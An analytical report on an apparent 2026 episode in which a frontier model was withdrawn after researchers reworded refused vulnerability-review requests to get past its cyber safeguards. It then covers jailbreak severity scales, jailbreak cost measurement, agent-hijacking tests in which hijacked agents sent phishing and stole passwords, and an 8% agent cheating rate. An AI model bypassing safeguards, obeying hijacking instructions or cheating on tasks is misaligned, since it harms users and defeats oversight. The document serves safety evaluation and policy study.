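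The report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

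Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement covered customers in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

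### What the Amazon researchers found

Neither Amazon nor the government has published the report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

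Her account appears in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security problems. Fable refused. When they reworded the request as one any programmer might make, it helped. In several further steps, they manually turned its output into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

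Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argues that removing a model's ability to help with this would inevitably make the model worse at repairing software. But a test that shows whether a repair works may also show how to attack an unrepaired system. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that she acknowledged someone could turn such scripts into attack code in several stages. She thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed that risk, according to Fortune (2026).

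Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws.

This is good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but it reveals less about the technique. A test on known or planted flaws can show that a safeguard fails, but not how well the model would find undiscovered flaws, which is what makes Mythos unusual. If the same rewording also worked on much harder code, Fable might succeed where the weaker models failed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check this without the report or the company's own test results.

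### Why officials acted

The government published no technical assessment and gave no details of the security concern in its letter. Its reasons are known mainly from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards separating Fable from the unrestricted model. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly".

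A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. By this account, officials were reacting to the company's behavior as well as to what the jailbreak could do. Their concern about its behavior was reasonable, because Anthropic had warned the world about Mythos and then had a commercial interest in calling a failure of its safeguards minor. But if the company's version of Friday is right, it had an hour and a half to respond to a threat that nobody had described to it.

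An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos. CNAS notes that in April the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet the US government did not restrict that model. The difference in capability helps explain why. If the danger depends on which abilities the safeguards block, a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model can be worse than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one. This reasoning is sound, but it justifies the shutdown only if the narrow jailbreak gave access to the dangerous abilities, and the published evidence doesn't show that it did.

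The jailbreak may not have been the only reason the government acted. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that an organization tied to China had used Mythos, although it was unclear which organization or how it got access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

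The form of the order fits this second explanation well. It covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards to bypass. It also restricted people by nationality, although a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. But officials asked for a fix first, according to Sacks, and they may have chosen export controls because they could impose them quickly. If both concerns contributed, the case is weaker evidence that the government would recall a model over a narrow jailbreak alone.

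The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

Amazon has not publicly explained its reasons. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. A shutdown threatened that investment, which gave Amazon a reason not to exaggerate the problem. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government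 to respond as it did.

### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic mainly objected that the government would essentially halt new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone. Whether that is true depends on what the standard was.

If the rule was to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak, Anthropic was right, because testers can find one in practically every model. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports suggesting that officials at one point insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that same month by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. Demanding perfect safeguards would therefore mean banning the models. But the proof does not show how long a jailbreak would take to find or how much harm it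 would do, so it gives no reason to ignore serious jailbreaks.

Officials may instead have meant a narrower rule that would require the developer of a model as capable as Mythos to fix a reported jailbreak or withdraw the model. By the official's account, no other company had such a model in June, so the rule would have stopped no other releases at first, but it would apply to more companies as they caught up. The official told Axios that any model at that level would need to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

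Anthropic and the government were closer on the principle than the shutdown suggests. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair process and clear technical grounds. It objected that this order had neither. Without a public account of the evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the company was underplaying a serious failure or the government was overreacting to a trivial one.

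None of the published arguments for the shutdown relied on harm to Fable's own users. Officials worried about what a few attackers might do to other people, and considered this reason enough to take the product away from everyone. That can be the right decision if the potential harm is large enough, but it doesn't show how safe the model was for ordinary users.

### The repair and what it cost

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks that weekend, but these had ended without a deal by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

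During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles other wordings. Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was right about the loss of usefulness, but Anthropic did block the technique. The security benefit is less clear, because Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, had found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. For these tasks, the new classifier may mostly have changed which model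 did the work.

Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards as they were before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to restrict the model.

In September, Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, so anyone could ask directly for much of what the Amazon researchers had to reword a request to get. This fits Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor, but it isn't independent confirmation because Anthropic made the decision itself. The company's public models still block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

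Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. These commitments are voluntary. The company asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The company wrote that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which findings were most urgent or for governments to decide when to act. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10.

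The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes. Two describe what an attacker gains, and two describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work that could do severe harm |
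| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

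Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in getting a language model to do what the user wants. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a professional hacker, but takes an AI expert several days to operate, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Under the draft, a jailbreak also counts as a smaller capability gain when its output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those two.

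To rate a jailbreak, the grader takes four steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Decide whether anything justifies a higher level. The grader can raise the provisional level but can't lower it.

The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one before. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

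The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise a level: the jailbreak produced something severe enough to require action by itself, it exploits a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. Because the adjustment can only raise the level, a developer can't argue a high score down after the calculation. But the grader still chooses the four scores, including the zero that can end the process at the first step.

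### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Log4Shell, Anthropic's example from earlier, shows how the same finding can get two different ratings. Applying the draft's rules to a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, or today gives:

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, since no other tool could find the flaw | Zero, since every scanner detects it |
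| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw, higher if it also finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on how much skill and how many attempts the technique takes | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on whether the technique is public | Not scored |
| Result | A provisional level, with good reason to raise it | CJS-0 |

The 2021 case shows why the option to raise a level matters. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score zero on breadth, which would hold down its total. But the draft gives this kind of output, an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software, as grounds for a higher level.

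The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the other tools people can use have changed. A CJS rating therefore needs a date, since it can later become too high or too low. Capability gain usually falls as other tools improve, while discoverability jumps as soon as someone publishes the technique.

The Amazon finding would get the lowest rating if Anthropic's account is right. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the most worrying output, so the grader would find no capability gain and stop there, even though the technique was easy and soon widely known. The same jailbreak might score much higher if the grader tried it on harder code and Fable found flaws that no other model could. The rating depends on whether graders score the output the finder asked for or the most the technique can do. For a decision about public safety, they should try to find out the latter before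 rating the gain as zero.

### Problems with the scale

Anthropic wrote the draft just after a damaging dispute about the severity of a jailbreak of one of its own models, and the first rule would have decided that dispute in its favour. The rule can still be right, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is a poor reason to recall a product. But Resilient Cyber warns that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, so he or she also has an interest in the outcome.

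Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also means that the baseline shifts as those tools improve. This resembles the earlier problem with the marginal-risk argument, where several equally capable chatbots were on the market at once, but it arises over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes an expert 100 days, and that each new generation of jailbroken models cuts the time by a fifth compared with the best previous tools. Each jailbreak would look like a modest improvement and might get a low rating. After ten generations, the attack would take about 11 days, even if no jailbreak had been rated severe.

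The least careful developer can also lower everyone else's ratings, because a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little risk once a similar model with weak safeguards is available. A government judging whether the whole industry is becoming too dangerous would need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

Another limitation is that the scale rates severity, not frequency. It helps estimate *s(x)*, how much harm a failure does, but not *p(x)*, how often people send the request. Discoverability and ease of weaponization give some idea of how common a jailbreak could become, but two jailbreaks could have the same rating even if five people have used one and 50,000 have used the other.

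Software security has had this problem with CVSS, which scores the severity of a flaw. Resilient Cyber points out that the score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines. Another system uses data on real attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would require companies to share far more about misuse than they do now.

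The draft also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The same technique would be much more dangerous in the second case, but its CJS rating would be the same unless the grader chose to raise it.

A jailbreak gets a discoverability score of zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. This is accurate, since publishing a technique makes it easier to use. But it would also give a developer who wanted low ratings another reason to discourage researchers from publishing. The Amazon case shows how hard it is to settle a dispute when the evidence stays private.

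Finally, the scale covers only cybersecurity. Someone would have to rewrite it for biology, where attackers need a laboratory as well as information. It excludes scams that involve no malicious software. It also assumes an attacker, so it can't rate failures that can hurt ordinary users directly. A model with no jailbreak above CJS-0 could still give harmful advice to someone in crisis after months of conversation.

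### Other proposals and early use

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's: universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, although real attackers often need help over many steps. The CNAS version also covers jailbreaks that work across several subjects, such as hacking and biology.

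The larger difference is that CNAS wants government agencies to do the rating. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them and testing them on models from across the industry. Depending on the risk, officials could then ask for a fix, limit access to people with a verified identity, or cut off public access. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, officials could have used such a process to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models before anyone ordered a shutdown. They would still have to work quickly, because a serious jailbreak could spread during testing.

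Anthropic has begun to use terms from its own severity scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level, so this does not rule out jailbreaks rated high. Anthropic would tell readers much more by publishing the number of known jailbreaks at each level, with the reasons for each rating.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared system would make it harder for one developer to choose a convenient standard during a dispute, but the industry would still be setting the standard for its own products.

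## How can evaluators combine worst-case and typical-case results?

Evaluators have no agreed formula for combining jailbreak results with results from ordinary use. Most publish the two side by side and leave readers to decide how much each should count. But some now measure the worst case in more informative ways than a success rate, and evaluators can combine those results with data on ordinary use to make a rough estimate of total harm.

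### Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, so it compares them by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The increase Davies reported, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, comes from two tests on biological misuse, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The later model required a new technique, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

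Timing stops only when the jailbreak reliably extracts prohibited information that is nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This requirement excludes the useless answers that inflate some attack success rates, but a novice still might not be able to use the information.

Davies said his team was working on better measures than the time testers take to find a jailbreak, which depends partly on their skill and on the attacks they already know. That time also doesn't show how long the jailbreak takes to use. If the expert who spent seven hours posted the technique online, the next person might need only a few minutes. Those seven hours therefore protect the public mainly if the developer can find and block new jailbreaks before they spread.

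UK AISI argues that slowing attackers down is worthwhile even though safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so poorly protected models will eventually be able to do what only the best models can do today. Strong safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare, which some researchers call an "adaptation buffer".

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in money. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, using requests about five categories of threat (chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive, and cyber). They made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and experts put together another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one category.

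| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is roughly the price of trying one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. If each attack cost $4 and one in 20 worked, the total would be about $80. When no attack works, the researchers can only estimate a minimum. An attacker might have to spend far more than $14,000, or might never succeed with these methods.

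FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because the jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one subject. According to the announcement, the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

The zeros in the table depend on which attacks FAR.AI chose. It left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which can be powerful but are often more complex and expensive. It also found no universal jailbreak of the older GPT-5.5, although the UK institute had found one within six hours in April, according to CNAS. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness by July, but the difference between the two results is a good reason not to treat a zero as proof of security.

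The failures of Grok and Gemini are more conclusive, because finding easy jailbreaks proves that they exist. Timm and colleagues write that other developers already use defences that would have prevented these jailbreaks, and therefore propose a minimum standard requiring models to resist attacks that are easy to find. Falling short shows that a developer has not kept up with its competitors, but a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

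Evaluators can also convert success rates into a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The November 2026 figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 of them for an even chance of breaking Astra's safeguards and about 12 for Neon's. Both numbers are low enough to matter if nobody stops the attacker after the first few attempts.

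### Testing with the safeguards on and off

Effort measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but not how much harm the model could do afterwards. An earlier FAR.AI post, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argues that companies should test every model without its safeguards, to see how bad a complete failure would be, and with them, to see how well they work. A model may look safe only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, in which case the same safeguards might be inadequate for its successor.

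The post illustrates this with four now-obsolete models. The researchers had no versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough for it to answer. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
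|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Evaluators could not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1 by the knowledge test alone, or o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro by the refusal test alone. But o1 would have been more dangerous than Gemini if somebody had stolen it and removed its safeguards. The post also recommends that companies test their safeguards under attack.

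Evaluators can also switch off one layer of safeguards at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model in three kinds of configuration: with all the safeguards customers would get, with its biological classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards at all. The model refused every request for help evading biosecurity screening when all safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused with only the classifiers off, so its refusal training was contributing almost nothing on this task.

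A test of the finished product would have missed this because the classifiers masked the weakness. Anyone who got past them would have met little further resistance. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The model came out on 17 November. In this case, worst-case testing led to a repair before release, although it covered only one kind of request.

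### How the US government compares models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has compared Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from the user's task. Agents running the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords. This result may matter more to someone choosing an AI assistant than the jailbreak figures do, because an ordinary user could become the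 victim.

The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying the results showed "American AI dominates". The department's interest in promoting American products does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason why independent replication would be useful.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, is more detailed. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, but tested their safeguards as available to the public. It did not remove any model's refusal training, so even the capability tests may understate what a model could do with no safeguards.

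CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose and sent each one to GLM-5.2, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and didn't state a malicious purpose. A jailbreak test alone would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, with or without a jailbreak, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

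CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not test any safeguards that Z.ai adds to its online service, but it tested the American models with their companies' classifiers. This comparison may be unfair to Z.ai's service, but it is realistic for an attacker who downloads the model. Such an attacker could also remove the refusal training, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. For open-weight models, the best guide to the worst case is therefore what the model can do without any safeguards.

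GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the 2026 assessment. This is better evidence than the comparison between its result and DeepSeek's much worse 94%. The requests and jailbreaks behind those two results may have differed, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese models had become safer.

### Several kinds of test in one system card

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, keeps several kinds of test apart:

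| Part of the card | Where the inputs come from | What the result is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | Requests chosen for difficulty | Checking behaviour on hard cases |
| Jailbreaks | Fixed attacks and attacks over several messages | Checking whether safeguards hold under attack |
| Hallucinations in cases flagged by users | Conversations that users reported | Checking whether the model still gets facts wrong where users noticed a problem |
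| Deployment simulation | OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool | Forecasting misbehaviour in that kind of work |

OpenAI's October card for two other models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also separates challenging prompts, jailbreaks and cases flagged by users.

This separation helps because a 5% failure rate on prompts chosen for difficulty is much less alarming than the same rate on a random sample of real conversations. Only the deployment simulation starts from ordinary work, done by people at an AI company using a coding tool. Their sessions may be a poor guide to how the model treats a teenager asking for advice. To estimate typical-case risk, a reader would also need the rates of serious harms and factual mistakes in a random sample of the public's conversations.

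### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Timm and colleagues write that a full safety case for an AI model needs detailed risk modelling, strong safeguards, rigorous testing and good security in general. They propose a minimum standard partly because it is much harder to define how much robustness is enough.

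For a developer who wants to show that a model won't give much help to anyone making a biological weapon, the argument might go like this:

1. State the threat model, such as a novice with six months and $10,000.
2. Test how much the model would help that person with its safeguards off.
3. Measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak with the safeguards on.
4. Show that monitoring would probably detect someone who kept trying for that long, and that the company would respond in time.
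5. Estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.
6. List the discoveries that would make the argument fail, such as a public jailbreak that works in minutes.

This gives each test result a role. Seven hours of expert work may be a strong barrier against the novice in step 1 but a weak one against a government laboratory. Outsiders can also challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe". If a developer had claimed that refusal training and classifiers were two independent layers of protection, SecureBio's finding would have disproved the claim for that kind of request.

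The fifth step is usually the hardest, because it depends on how many people would try and what they would do with the answers. The developer also has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion, so outside reviewers need access to the evidence. A safety case for misuse does not cover bad medical advice or failures in long conversations with vulnerable users, so the developer would have to make a separate argument for those.

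### Adding up the expected harm

Some evaluators combine different tests into a single score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, presents an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attacks.

A single score is convenient, but evaluators have to choose how much weight to give each kind of failure. Gray Swan reports that agents using Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Averaging this with the model's 5.7% failure rate on chemical weapons would count one instance of cheating the same as one failure of a weapons safeguard, and would ignore how much more often people ask for help with ordinary work than with weapons.

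*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity. The paper recommends calculating risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, and estimating likelihood by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request.

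In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hate and toxicity requests were also more common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The estimated failures per 100,000 queries were therefore about 1.1 for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference, although the failure rates on the test requests differed only about twofold. The model and the conversations are old, and the method assumes that real requests are as likely to succeed as the test requests, but it is still a clear improvement on comparing refusal rates alone.

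The same idea can bring attackers and ordinary users into one calculation:

expected harm = sum over all groups of (*N* × *q* × *h*)

For attackers, *N* is the number of attempts, *q* is the chance that an attempt gives harmful uplift, and *h* is the average harm that results. For ordinary users, *N* is the number of sessions, *q* is the chance of a harmful failure, and *h* is the harm from one failure.

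Suppose two models each handle 100 million ordinary sessions and 10,000 malicious attempts. Model A fails in one in 10,000 ordinary sessions and gives harmful uplift in 50% of malicious attempts. Model B fails in one in 1,000 ordinary sessions but gives harmful uplift in 1% of malicious attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Successful misuse | 5,000 | 100 |
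| Total harm if one misuse equals 1 ordinary failure | 15,000 | 100,100 |
| Total harm if one misuse equals 18 | 100,000 | 101,800 |
| Total harm if one misuse equals 100 | 510,000 | 110,000 |

An evaluator who looked only at ordinary use would call A ten times as safe as B, while one who looked only at jailbreaks would call B fifty times as safe as A. B has 90,000 more ordinary failures than A but 4,900 fewer successful misuses. A and B therefore do equal total harm when one misuse does about 18.4 times as much harm as one ordinary failure (90,000 ÷ 4,900). A is safer overall if the ratio is lower, and B is safer if it is higher.

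Almost any successful fraud would do more than 18 times the harm of an ordinary failure if that failure is a wrong answer that wastes ten minutes, but many kinds of misuse would do less than 18 times the harm if it is dangerous advice to someone in crisis. The two evaluators could therefore agree about every test result and still rank the models differently.

### Which inputs are known

A developer can measure some of these inputs well but would have to guess at others:

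| Input | Possible evidence | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ordinary sessions | The developer's own records | Very well |
| Ordinary failure rate | Random samples of conversations, checked by people | Fairly well for common failures |
| Number of malicious attempts | Monitoring and investigations | Poorly |
| Chance that a jailbreak works | Adversarial testing | Fairly well for the attacks tested |
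| Uplift from a successful jailbreak | Experiments with people | Well for a few tasks, poorly for most |
| Harm from each failure or misuse | Past cases and expert judgement | Poorly, especially for disasters |

Even measuring the ordinary failure rate takes work. A random sample of a million of model A's sessions would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. An automated judge would flag the failures, but people would have to check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged sessions to correct for its errors, as with counts of misuse.

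The number of malicious attempts is much less certain, and it directly affects the answer. With 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000, one misuse would have to do about 184 times as much harm as an ordinary failure for B to be safer. With 100,000 attempts, it would have to do only about 1.8 times as much.

Evidence on uplift has improved since the 2024 studies that found little benefit from AI. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for people using a leading AI model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the AI group. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, but the institute also reports that novices with a language model can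 succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

The calculation also assumes that A and B attract equal numbers of attackers, although people who want to misuse a model have good reason to choose A. If the 9,900 people whose attempts failed on B then tried A, about 4,950 would succeed. Adding the 100 who succeeded on B gives about 5,050, slightly more than if all 10,000 had tried only A. B's safeguards would make its record look excellent but prevent no misuse overall. FAR.AI likewise warns that attackers can search for a weaker model. In practice, some people would give up or get caught while looking for another model, so good safeguards on one product probably still help.

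### When the harm could be catastrophic

A rough sum can still be useful for most fraud or bad advice, but for disasters it can give a false sense of precision. Suppose each successful misuse in the illustration had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that killed ten million people. The 5,000 successes on A would then add 50,000 expected deaths, and the 100 on B would add 1,000. If the chance were one in a billion, the totals would be 50 and 1. The choice between these chances changes the result a thousandfold, and nobody has data that could settle which is closer to the truth.

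The average also describes an outcome that would never happen. If each success had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic, A's 5,000 successes would most likely cause none, with about a 0.5% chance of causing at least one. A developer can study 10,000 bad answers and improve the next version but can't undo a pandemic.

A sum also lets developers trade one kind of harm against another. A developer using one might accept weaker safeguards against biological weapons because the new model gave slightly better answers to 100 million people. Anyone killed in a resulting pandemic might never have used the model, and many people would reject that trade even if the expected total favoured it.

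For catastrophic risks, evaluators often set a threshold, a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and require strong safeguards for any model that reaches it, however well it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for two levels of biological capability, High and Critical, as well as sections on safeguards and threat modelling.

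A threshold doesn't require an estimate of how many people will attack or die, but somebody still has to decide where to set it. In its chemistry example, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* uses limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and describes both as arbitrary. Only GPT-4o exceeded both. A model above the knowledge limit would pass if it answered 19% of dangerous requests and fail if it answered 21%, although it would be almost equally dangerous in either case. Thresholds that apply to one model at a time can also miss the combined risk from many models just below the limit.

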